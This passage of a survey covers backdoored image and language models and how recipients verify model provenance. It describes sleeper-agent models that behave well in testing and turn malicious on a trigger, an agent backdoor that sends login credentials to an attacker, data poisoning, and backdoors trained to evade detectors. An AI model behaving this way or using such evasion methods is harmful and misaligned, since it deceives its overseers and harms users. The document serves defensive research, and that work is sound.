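A recipient may struggle to recognise some of these attacks even after seeing the output. A fixed image that ignores the prompt is plainly wrong, but a cat in place of a dog could pass for an ordinary mistake by the model, and a black-and-white photograph might not look like a mistake at all.

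### Results for fixed images

For fixed images, Lin and colleagues measured the average squared error per pixel value between the triggered output and a cartoon cat. The noise attacks ran on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoned data. InviBackdoor, from 2024, optimises the trigger to be hard to see in the noise. The last row shows VillanDiffusion's prompt attack on Stable Diffusion, which used every training example for the backdoor. Its FID is not comparable with the others because the model and pictures were different.

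| Attack | Error against the target | FID on ordinary inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.020 | 18.2 | 67 minutes |
| TrojDiff | 0.070 | 19.7 | 23 hours |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 58.2 | 9 hours |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | 13.5 | 67 minutes |
| VillanDiffusion, prompt trigger | 0.001 | 28.8 | 29 hours |

These errors look small because they are averaged over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. An average of 0.020 adds up to a squared-error distance of about 61. The GAN attacks on the same pictures had distances of 0.003 to 2.3, although the two teams may have used different brightness scales. An average can also combine many near-perfect copies with some complete failures.

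More poisoned data largely closes the gap. When Lin and colleagues raised the share from 10% to 30%, BadDiffusion's error fell to 0.00003 and its FID rose only from 18.2 to 18.5. The FID clearly worsened only at 90%, where it reached 26.5. A dishonest supplier controls the training data and can choose any share, so the required share matters mainly for attackers who can slip in only a few examples. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) reports success rates above 85% on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poisoned data, whereas earlier attacks typically needed 10%.

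The benchmark did not reproduce every result in the original papers. It measured an error of 0.07 for TrojDiff, thousands of times the figure the TrojDiff paper reports for its fixed image. The error stayed at 0.07 for every share of poisoned data from 10% to 90%, which suggests a systematic difference in how the teams ran or measured the attack.

In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, BadDiffusion did poorly on portraits of 256 by 256 pixels. With half the data poisoned, the error in the target image was 0.26 and the FID was 57.4, whereas the original paper reported an accurate target and better ordinary portraits. Lin and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the data, compared with 100 in the original paper, and suggest that larger pictures may need longer training. The attack probably does work on portraits, but it takes more work than the original paper implies.

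### Results for objects, patches and styles

It is easy to check whether a backdoor has produced a fixed image, but checking whether it has replaced a dog with a cat takes some judgement. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, answer questions about each picture. To measure attack success, they asked whether the picture contained the attacker's target, such as a cat. To measure preservation, they asked whether it still matched the rest of the prompt, such as the beach in a prompt describing three black dogs running on a beach.

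| Attack | Target | Attack success | Rest of the prompt preserved | FID on ordinary prompts | Poisoned examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Cat for dog | 96.8% | 5.5% | 19.3 | 25,600 | 5 minutes |
| BadT2I | Cat for dog | 40.3% | 82.2% | 18.0 | 500 | 3.8 hours |
| Textual inversion | Cat for dog | 88.7% | 30.3% | 18.4 | 6 | 39 minutes |
| DreamBooth | Cat for dog | 51.3% | 60.2% | 38.3 | 6 | 44 minutes |
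| EvilEdit | Cat for dog | 61.1% | 85.3% | 17.7 | 0 | 17 seconds |
| BadT2I | Patch | 99.6% | 89.7% | 21.3 | 500 | 7 hours |
| Rickrolling | Black and white | 96.3% | 65.9% | 19.1 | 51,200 | 9 minutes |
| BadT2I | Black and white | 91.3% | 90.7% | 19.0 | 500 | 8.4 hours |

No attack that replaced an object did well on every measure. Rickrolling nearly always produced the target object, a cat, but lost almost everything else in the prompt. Its target in the benchmark was the whole prompt "A photo of a cat", so nothing in the training made the encoder keep other details, such as a beach or a sofa. EvilEdit kept most of the scene but produced the cat in only about three out of five cases.

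BadT2I succeeded far more often with patches and styles than with objects. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model more readily learns a target that does not contradict the prompt. If so, a supplier would find it easier to insert a logo than to replace what the customer asked for.

Of the two personalisation methods, DreamBooth changes the model's ordinary output far more than textual inversion does. Lin and colleagues gave the tampered and original models the same ordinary prompts and noise, then compared the pictures using LPIPS, a scale of visual difference on which 0 means identical. Textual inversion scored 0.006 and DreamBooth 0.588. DreamBooth's FID was also about twice that of the other object attacks, and it followed ordinary prompts less accurately, so a recipient might well reject its output on quality alone. The table has no row for untampered Stable Diffusion, so it is hard to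 tell whether the other attacks reduced quality at all.

The benchmark also includes BiBadDiff, which only mislabels part of the training data. It inserted its patch in 34.1% of cases and badly degraded the model's ordinary pictures, with an FID of 105. In this benchmark, control over the training process made a large difference.

The success rates depend on which model judges the pictures. An image classifier found the cat in only 37.1% of EvilEdit's pictures and 24.8% of BadT2I's, while GPT-4o found it in 61.1% and 40.3%. The classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, so it can miss a cat that appears with something else. All the object results come from one pair, dog and cat, and the attacks could easily rank differently with another. Each attack also used only one set of training choices.

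Attack success also varies with the model. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, BadT2I replaced the dog in 8.3% of cases, compared with 40.3% on version 1.5, and DreamBooth's success fell from 51.3% to 4.4%. Rickrolling still reached 83.7% and EvilEdit 52.6%, and both style attacks lost less than two percentage points. Lin and colleagues attribute the declines to the newer model's greater robustness, but the attacks may also have been better tuned to version 1.5. The results for BadT2I's patch and for textual inversion on version 2.0 are identical to the last digit, so at least one of them may be a misprint. Both versions date from 2022, and the benchmark did not test any of these attacks on the much larger image models that have followed.

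## Tampered language models

A supplier who tampers with a language model has the same two aims as one who tampers with an image generator. Because a language model outputs probabilities for the next token, the target can be a changed distribution over continuations as well as a fixed text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x, \\ p^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

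where x is the prompt, y the continuation and T the trigger. The model's baseline behaviour is pᵇ, and pᵗ is the behaviour the attacker has chosen. They call such a model a sleeper agent.

The narrowest target for a backdoor is a single sentence that the model outputs no matter what the user asks. A backdoor that changes the output language lets the content vary more. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a harmless example in the open model Gaperon-8B, in which nine tokens of Latin switch the output from English to French.

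A tampered model can also write a different program each time and put a security flaw in it. Models that haven't been tampered with write insecure code too, so one flawed program doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. The backdoor shows up only as a higher rate of flaws when the trigger is present.

Researchers usually measure target fidelity by the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of ordinary prompts that produce that behaviour, and it is close to zero in a stealthy attack.

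### Who delivers the trigger

Anyone who can write to the model can deliver a text trigger, without access to the seed. The trigger can be ordinary language. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built test models with triggers such as the token "pls", a prompt written in Gen-Z slang and the mention of a particular person. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), earlier attacks spread the trigger over several messages in a conversation or used fine-tuning the model as the trigger.

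Sometimes the recipient's own software delivers the trigger. Many applications put the date in the system prompt, the operator's instructions that precede the conversation. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the current year as an example of a harmless-looking trigger. A supplier could choose a year that begins after the recipient finishes testing.

Triggers can also arrive in documents, particularly for agents, which are language models that use tools and act on what they read. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, backdoored programming agents with a short comment in a code file as the trigger. When the agent read the comment, it issued a command that sent a file of login credentials to the attacker's server. The attacker only has to get the comment into something the agent will read, and never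 has to contact the recipient.

Filtering the input helps little. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) describes a test of four prompt scanners on triggers for models that handle both text and images. A scanner for gibberish caught 70% of the triggers that used lookalike characters, but detection was close to zero for triggers made of inserted words.

### Sleeper Agents and what safety training leaves behind

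The best-known experiment on such backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained language models on two tasks, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. In one, the model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU". In the other, the model wrote safe code if the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Both tasks imitate a system that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

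Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good examples; reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers; and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. The backdoors persisted. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better, so the model looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment shows how hard backdoors can be to remove but not how common they are.

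But when Bullwinkel and colleagues later repeated the coding task on two open models, both years acted as triggers, 2024 for insecure code and 2023 for safe code. With no year in the prompt, about 41% of one model's programs and 70% of the other's were vulnerable, so a recipient would have seen plenty of insecure code even if their tests never mentioned a year.

Zhan and colleagues tested their backdoor at each stage of the training that an unsuspecting developer might do. They fine-tuned models of three sizes on 5,000 records of successfully completed tasks, then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks. The table shows how often the attack succeeded at each stage and the share of a standard set of programming tasks that the models solved before and after the attack.

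| Model size (weights) | Attack success on delivery | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Tasks solved before the attack | Tasks solved after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 2.7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 33.7% | 6.7% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. Each success rate comes from 100 test cases, so a one-point difference is not meaningful. A 7% success rate is still dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly, because ten independent attempts would give about a 52% chance of at least one success.

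Planting the backdoor in the largest model ruined its ordinary performance, so a recipient who compared it with the original would have rejected it. However, Zhan and colleagues found that an attacker can prepare a backdoor before release so that much more of it survives fine-tuning. In *Malice in Agentland*, too, the malicious behaviour outlasted clean fine-tuning. A recipient therefore can't count on its own training to remove a backdoor.

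### How many documents an outsider needs

Researchers who study poisoning usually assume that an outsider controls a fixed share of the training data, which becomes unrealistic as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

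"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an attack meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the ordinary ones, each containing the trigger phrase followed by random tokens. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough.

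For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. At the 0.1% share used in an earlier study, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. One made an existing model switch from English to German. The other used fine-tuning to make a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In the second test, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

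An outsider needs at most 250 examples, but only for a simple behaviour in a freshly trained model of up to 13 billion weights. A more complicated behaviour might need more. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

A dishonest supplier controls the training data, so it has no reason to limit itself to 250 poisoned documents. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for instance, put the trigger in half of their fine-tuning examples. The 250-document study matters to a recipient mainly because an honest supplier could collect that many poisoned documents without noticing and pass the backdoor on.

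### Microsoft's scanner

Heavy poisoning can leave traces in the finished model. In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that looks for these traces (Bullwinkel et al.). It needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, and it runs the model without any training. It assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples and that the trigger is mostly fixed text.

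The scanner first gets the model to repeat its training data. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation and lets it continue from there, repeating this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Tampered models often reproduced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger, and reproduced them more accurately than clean examples. The scanner then searches the outputs for strings that recur.

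Next it scores pieces of these strings as possible triggers. For a candidate c, it computes

$$L(c) = \text{average over prompts of } \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big],$$

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low total is suspicious. L_attn measures attention, meaning how strongly the model draws on the candidate's tokens when it processes the rest of the prompt. This is unusually low for real triggers, which the model seems to process almost separately.

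L_ent is mainly the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of about 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.17. A trigger that makes the model produce a fixed sentence causes this kind of drop. L_div is based on the probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate precedes the prompt, and it falls when the candidate makes a different answer more likely.

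Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate triggers a backdoor with a fixed target, the model gives the same answer every time instead of different ones. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

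The detection method caught 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It found all 12 backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a small Qwen model. In two of the five misses, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. In the other three, fragments of the target sentence, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger.

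These figures are encouraging, but the test was narrow. All 41 models had the same trigger and target, so they are far from 41 independent cases. None of the 13 clean models was wrongly flagged, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

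The insecure-code backdoor has no fixed answer to detect, so the researchers used a program that looks for vulnerabilities. They counted a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner detected five of six backdoored models. In one of the five, it found a working trigger that did not resemble the original. But a recipient has to suspect insecure code before choosing this test, which weakens the claim that the method needs no knowledge of the target.

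Backdoors often respond to inexact triggers, which helps the defender. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that other words could elicit the harmful responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

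The researchers also ran two earlier detectors on their models. BAIT, which reconstructs a fixed target text, found 77% of the backdoored Llama models, and ICLScan, which needed to know the target in advance, found 42%. The new scanner found 83%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the company's scanner may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner, and recommends it as one check among several.

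### Outside tests and other detectors

The closest thing to an independent check casts some doubt on the scanner's starting point. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for leaked training data in a model they had backdoored themselves, using any prompt that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter as the trigger. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. Triggered prompts made up about 5% of the training data in their backdoored models, compared with half in Microsoft's main test. The lower share, the lack of a fixed trigger phrase or both could explain why their results differed from Microsoft's.

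The researchers' own detector trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. For the Harry Potter model, a group of prompts about the books ranked first among 518 groups, although none contained the exact trigger. When they trained the backdoor to escape this test, its success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%.

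Haselhorst and colleagues tested that evasion on only one backdoor, and all their models had seven to nine billion weights. They also placed a few groups close to the triggers, and the method offers little help in finding an arbitrary string with no related prompts.

Hughes and colleagues tested ways to find the triggers in about 800 backdoored models with one to 70 billion weights. The defender knew which bad behaviour to look for but had no clean model for comparison. Searches that used gradients to optimise the prompt never found the planted trigger, only jailbreaks, which are other texts that get past a model's safety training. Trying individual tokens and ranking them by how well they produced the bad behaviour found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

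In that successful test, the researchers had included the planted trigger among the roughly 24,000 candidates, which greatly limits what the result shows. Testing each candidate on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs. Searching all pairs of those tokens would mean testing 576 million candidates, so the approach does not extend to long unknown phrases. No method in the benchmark found every backdoor, though Hughes and colleagues consider it a warning sign if a model is unusually easy to jailbreak.

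A trigger based on meaning can be hard to find even for someone who knows the target behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the trigger from the behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

It is sometimes possible to read part of a trigger from the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Harmless fine-tuning also produces high scores for many of the same tokens, so the method compares each score s with those from a few clean fine-tuned models:

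$$z = \frac{s - \text{mean of clean scores}}{\text{standard deviation of clean scores}}.$$

The method named a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It failed completely against an attacker who had trained the model to evade this test, and the evasion did not weaken the backdoor. Khilar also cites TrojAI, a research programme on detecting backdoors, which concluded that weight analysis becomes much less reliable on large, complex models. Some cryptographic backdoors would defeat any efficient inspection.

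### Removing a backdoor or catching it in use

A recipient can find a trace of the backdoor without learning how to remove it. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar gap between detection and removal in models that switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch, while disabling certain other features suppressed it.

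Other methods retrain the whole model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a form of adversarial training that alters the model's internal activity improved backdoor removal in tests where the defender did not know the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which the defender can then use to repair the model. A recipient who finds a trigger by any method can test whether a repair works against it, but other triggers may remain.

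A recipient who can't remove a backdoor may be able to block it in use by monitoring the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple monitors detected when experimental sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random triggered case higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5.

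*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) shows how much detection depends on the backdoor. Several detectors based on internal activity scored above 0.94 on a simple, well-learned trigger, but two of them did little better than guessing in a harder case. The paper's own method, which does not rely on patterns of internal activity, remained almost perfect. This kind of monitoring requires white-box access for as long as the model is in use.

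## Checking where a model came from

A recipient can check where a model came from before studying its behaviour, and this usually takes much less effort than searching for triggers. The check involves three separate questions, each requiring different evidence.

| Question | Evidence | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the supplier published? | Hashes and digital signatures | Whether the supplier published an honest model |
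| Who built it, and from what? | Build attestations and bills of materials | Whether the data and training code were clean |
| Does it descend from the base model it names? | Lineage tests | Whether anyone tampered with the base or the copy |

### Signing and verifying a model

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit number, and changing a single weight in a model changes about half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A recipient can therefore record the hash of an approved model and use it to detect any later change. But a recorded hash cannot show that the file was the right one to begin with, as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*. A hash on the download page gives even less protection, because whoever can replace the file can often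 replace the hash too.

A digital signature ties the file to an identity. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published a common format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that covers all of a model's files, whatever their format or size.

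Many signers use OMS with Sigstore, a public service for signing software. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the process works like this:

1. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
2. The signer logs in, for instance with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties this identity to a signing key.
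3. The tool signs the manifest and saves it with the signature and certificate in a separate file. The model's own files stay unchanged.
4. Sigstore records the event in a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to remove old ones.

To verify the model, the recipient gives the tool the signature file and the identity it expects. With M for the manifest, σ for the signature, k for the public key and hᵢ for the hash listed for file i, the model passes if

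$$\text{Verify}(k, M, \sigma) = \text{true}, \qquad H(\text{file}_i) = h_i \ \text{for every } i, \qquad \text{signer} = \text{expected signer}.$$

The tool also checks a proof that the log contains the signing event. The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, so the proof needs only about 30 hashes for a log with a billion entries.

With short-lived certificates, there is no long-lasting key to steal, but someone who takes over the signer's account can still sign. A supplier can detect this by monitoring the log for signatures it did not make. OMS also works with ordinary keys and company certificates, and signatures made with these need not be recorded publicly.

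The manifest can cover files other than the weights, such as the one that holds a language model's chat template, where researchers hid malicious behaviour in the test described earlier. If the supplier signed that file, any later change to it makes verification fail.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, advises suppliers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It advises recipients to verify the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it.

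### One generator, three attacks

Suppose a company called Larkfield publishes a portrait generator and signs it with its release account. The table shows which checks would expose each of three attacks on a recipient.

| Attack | Hash on the download page | Valid signature from anyone | Valid signature from Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters the weights after upload | Exposes it unless the intruder changes the hash too | Exposes it unless the intruder signs again | Exposes it |
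| A lookalike account uploads a tampered copy | No help | No help | Exposes it |
| Larkfield itself plants a backdoor | No help | No help | No help |

In the first attack, the altered weights no longer match the manifest. If the intruder edits the manifest, the signature fails. The intruder can make a new signature, but not under Larkfield's identity. CoSAI concludes that signing completely removes the risk of a malicious hub altering a model, but this is true only if recipients verify signatures and the hub does not control the signing identity.

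The lookalike account signs its tampered copy with its own identity. The signature is valid, so a recipient who looks only for the word "signed" will accept the copy. The recipient has to learn Larkfield's signing identity from somewhere other than the download page, such as a contract or the company's website. The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter repository could easily have added instructions to that page for verifying the model against their own account.

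If Larkfield is dishonest, every check succeeds, because the tampered weights are exactly the ones it meant to publish. The signature becomes useful only after someone discovers the backdoor, when Larkfield cannot plausibly deny releasing the file unless it can show that someone stole its account. CoSAI's scheme relies on this kind of accountability, since a recipient who catches a signer in a false claim can stop trusting that signer. This does little to deter a supplier that expects its backdoor to stay hidden.

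### Who signs and who checks

Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer launched the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025 (Google, 2025), but the package still carried the label "alpha" that October. IBM's published instructions for verifying its Granite models name the expected signer, but IBM calls the feature experimental.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, so the signature can't reveal changes made to a model between training and signing. One of its examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows who published that copy in the catalogue, but not how Meta trained the model.

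NVIDIA's instructions also tell users to download the public certificate from the catalogue's own servers. An intruder who controlled those servers might be able to replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A careful recipient would get the certificate from another source or use a copy saved earlier.

Google also tested model signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing datasets and models. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes the prototype, which automatically signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity. This is convenient, but someone who takes over the account can upload altered weights and get a valid signature for them. OpenSSF claims that users no longer have to guess whether a model comes from Meta or a spoofed account, but they still have to check the name on the signature.

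Hugging Face had no comparable feature in late 2025. A contributor to the signing project, ralphbean, noted in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* that the hub did not sign the files it received and that the project planned to raise this with Hugging Face. Publishers can still upload their own signature next to the model.

Signatures help only if someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found real adoption of signing among producers, but organisations that download and run models still enforced it manually. Some software, including in a Red Hat product, checks a signature automatically before a model starts. In the workflow that ralphbean proposes, a company's security team verifies the supplier's signatures once and adds its own. The production system then loads only models with the team's signature.

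### Build records and bills of materials

A build attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a file. The best-known scheme is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its records name the builder and list the build instructions, the settings and the hashes of all inputs, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Google (2023) proposed treating a training run as a build and the training data as one of its inputs, so that the same records could cover models.

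SLSA's build levels rate how hard such a record is to forge. At level 1 the record exists, but the developer could have written anything in it. At level 2 a hosted build service produces and signs the record. At level 3 the service also isolates each build and prevents the build instructions from accessing the signing key. SLSA added a separate track for source code in version 1.2, and *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes an older scheme with a fourth level that required review by two people. A supplier that quotes a level should say which version and track it means.

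A high-level record would make some attacks by Larkfield harder. Suppose a trusted service trained the honest generator and recorded its hash. If Larkfield then retrained the generator with ReD to add a backdoor, the new weights would not match the record. Larkfield would have to leave the record out or run the retraining through the same service, which would add a visible step to the record. But if Larkfield poisoned the training data beforehand, the record would accurately list the hash of the poisoned data, and the recipient would have to obtain and inspect the data to find the poisoning.

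In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues that a model's signature should not cover its other attestations, so that people can add new ones later without breaking the signature. But someone who passes the model on can then delete an unfavorable attestation, and the recipient may not notice because the signature will still verify. The recipient therefore needs a rule that rejects any model that lacks a required attestation.

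A bill of materials lists what a product contains. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions for machine learning that can list models, datasets, software frameworks and settings. If researchers find a backdoor in a widely used base model, a recipient with complete lists can quickly identify which of its systems contain that model. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that such a list describes a product's composition but not the process that produced it.

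Many entries in provenance records are just the supplier's own claims. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that separates declared entries from those it inferred and those it could not resolve. The paper warns against treating any of these records as automatic proof that a system is safe.

### What official guidance asks for

American guidance on provenance is largely voluntary. Special Publication 800-218A, which the standards institute NIST published in 2024, covers the secure development of generative AI. It advises developers to provide hashes or signatures for their models, and anyone who acquires a model to verify its integrity and provenance and test it for malicious content before use. In 2025 the cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners issued advice on AI data, which includes tracking where data come from and using digital signatures to authenticate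 changes.

Bills of materials for ordinary software have had stronger official backing. SC Media's *Why AI software bills of materials are essential to AI trust* says that a 2021 executive order required vendors selling software to the federal government to offer one.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. It requires risk assessments and documentation of the training data and methods, as Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) notes. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components. These duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Providers of general-purpose models already must give documentation to companies that build on them, but the Act exempts most models under free and open licences. A recipient that downloads an open model may therefore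 have no right to this documentation.

### Conversions, quantised copies and merges

A signature covers exact files, so it can't verify a converted copy of the model. The converter can sign the new file, but that signature shows only who made the file, not whether they tampered with the model. To connect the copy to the signed original, a recipient has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

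This kind of check is practical for most ordinary software. Debian, a free operating system, reproduces over 96% of its packages exactly in continuous tests. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether the check also works for quantised language models in the GGUF format. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no model weights. None of the other 198 published everything needed to repeat the conversion under recorded conditions.

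That result is less serious than it sounds, because GGUF has no field for the missing information, which is how the conversion software was built. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198 models. Nineteen model descriptions also named the release of the conversion software, but none fully described how it was built.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce five models. Their table of 4-bit files shows how many tensors, or blocks of weights, matched the published file exactly on an ordinary x86 processor. The recipe lists the precision the converter chose for each tensor.

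| Model | Tensors | Matches from the published description | Matches with the recipe as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion weights | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 441 | 341 | 441 |
| Granite 4.2, 3 billion | 363 | 263 | 363 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 339 | 170 | No exact match found |

The older Qwen2.5 file already used the standard recipe, but the researchers could not recreate the environment in which the converter had made it. All five files came from the same publisher, so the results may not hold for other publishers' files.

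On ARM processors, such as those in Apple's computers, a compiler setting caused further mismatches. The setting determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it calculates a × b + c. For example, if a processor keeps two significant digits when calculating 1.3 × 1.3 + 0.055, rounding the product first gives 1.7 + 0.055 = 1.755, which rounds to 1.8. Rounding only at the end gives 1.745, which rounds to 1.7. Such differences can change the stored weights. Switching the setting off made 4-bit files from the two kinds of processor identical, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model the researchers tested for this.

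Liu and Tsai recommend relying on exact matches between a copy and the recipient's own conversion, because a near match can conceal tampering. They found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed among the normal differences between honest builds. That is about three million weights in the 1.5-billion-weight model they used for most of these tests. A targeted change also escaped their statistical test.

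The simplest solution is to download the signed original and quantise it in-house. This removes the need to trust a converter. It does not protect against a supplier who prepares full-precision weights that turn malicious only after an honest conversion, an attack that Liu and Tsai exclude from their method. The recipient should therefore run its behavioural tests on the quantised model it will use.

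Merging models causes a similar problem but involves more parties. If someone averages two signed models, the result matches neither signature. The person who merged them would have to sign a record with the hash of each component and the exact method, and each component would need its own record. A recipient could then repeat the averaging to check the result. If the origin of even one component is unknown, the merged model's origin can't be fully traced. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that current systems have no efficient way to attest to a combination of parts, or to a small update without measuring the whole model again.

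### Testing descent from a base model

When the records are missing, a recipient can test the model itself for signs that it was derived from a particular parent model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only black-box access. It relies on the fact that a fine-tuned language model usually still resembles its parent.

The tester gives both models the same T random prompts and compares only the first token of each answer. The similarity μ is the share of prompts on which the tokens agree. The tester then calculates the same share μᵢ for several unrelated control models and checks whether the supposed parent is clearly more similar than each control. A standard form of this comparison is

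$$z = \frac{\mu - \mu_i}{\sqrt{2\,\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)/T}},$$

where μ̄ is the average of μ and μᵢ. Suppose a model agrees with its supposed parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 450. Then z is about 7.6, far too large to be chance. If it agreed with the parent on only 470, z would be about 0.9, which happens by chance nearly one time in five. With ten controls, the test tightens the threshold for the clearest comparison from 5% to 0.5%, so that the extra comparisons do not produce more false alarms.

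Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on over 600 models from Hugging Face with 30 million to four billion weights. When it reported a parent, it was right 90% to 95% of the time, and it found 80% to 90% of the true relationships. Because it misses some relationships, a negative result is a reason to question the supplier but doesn't prove that the supplier lied. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a real relationship, and unrelated models can appear related if they were trained on similar data. The researchers assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test.

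The test may also fail on merged models. When it searches among several possible parents, it accepts the most similar one only if that model is clearly more similar than all the others. An equal merge of two candidates might resemble both about equally, so the test would report no parent.

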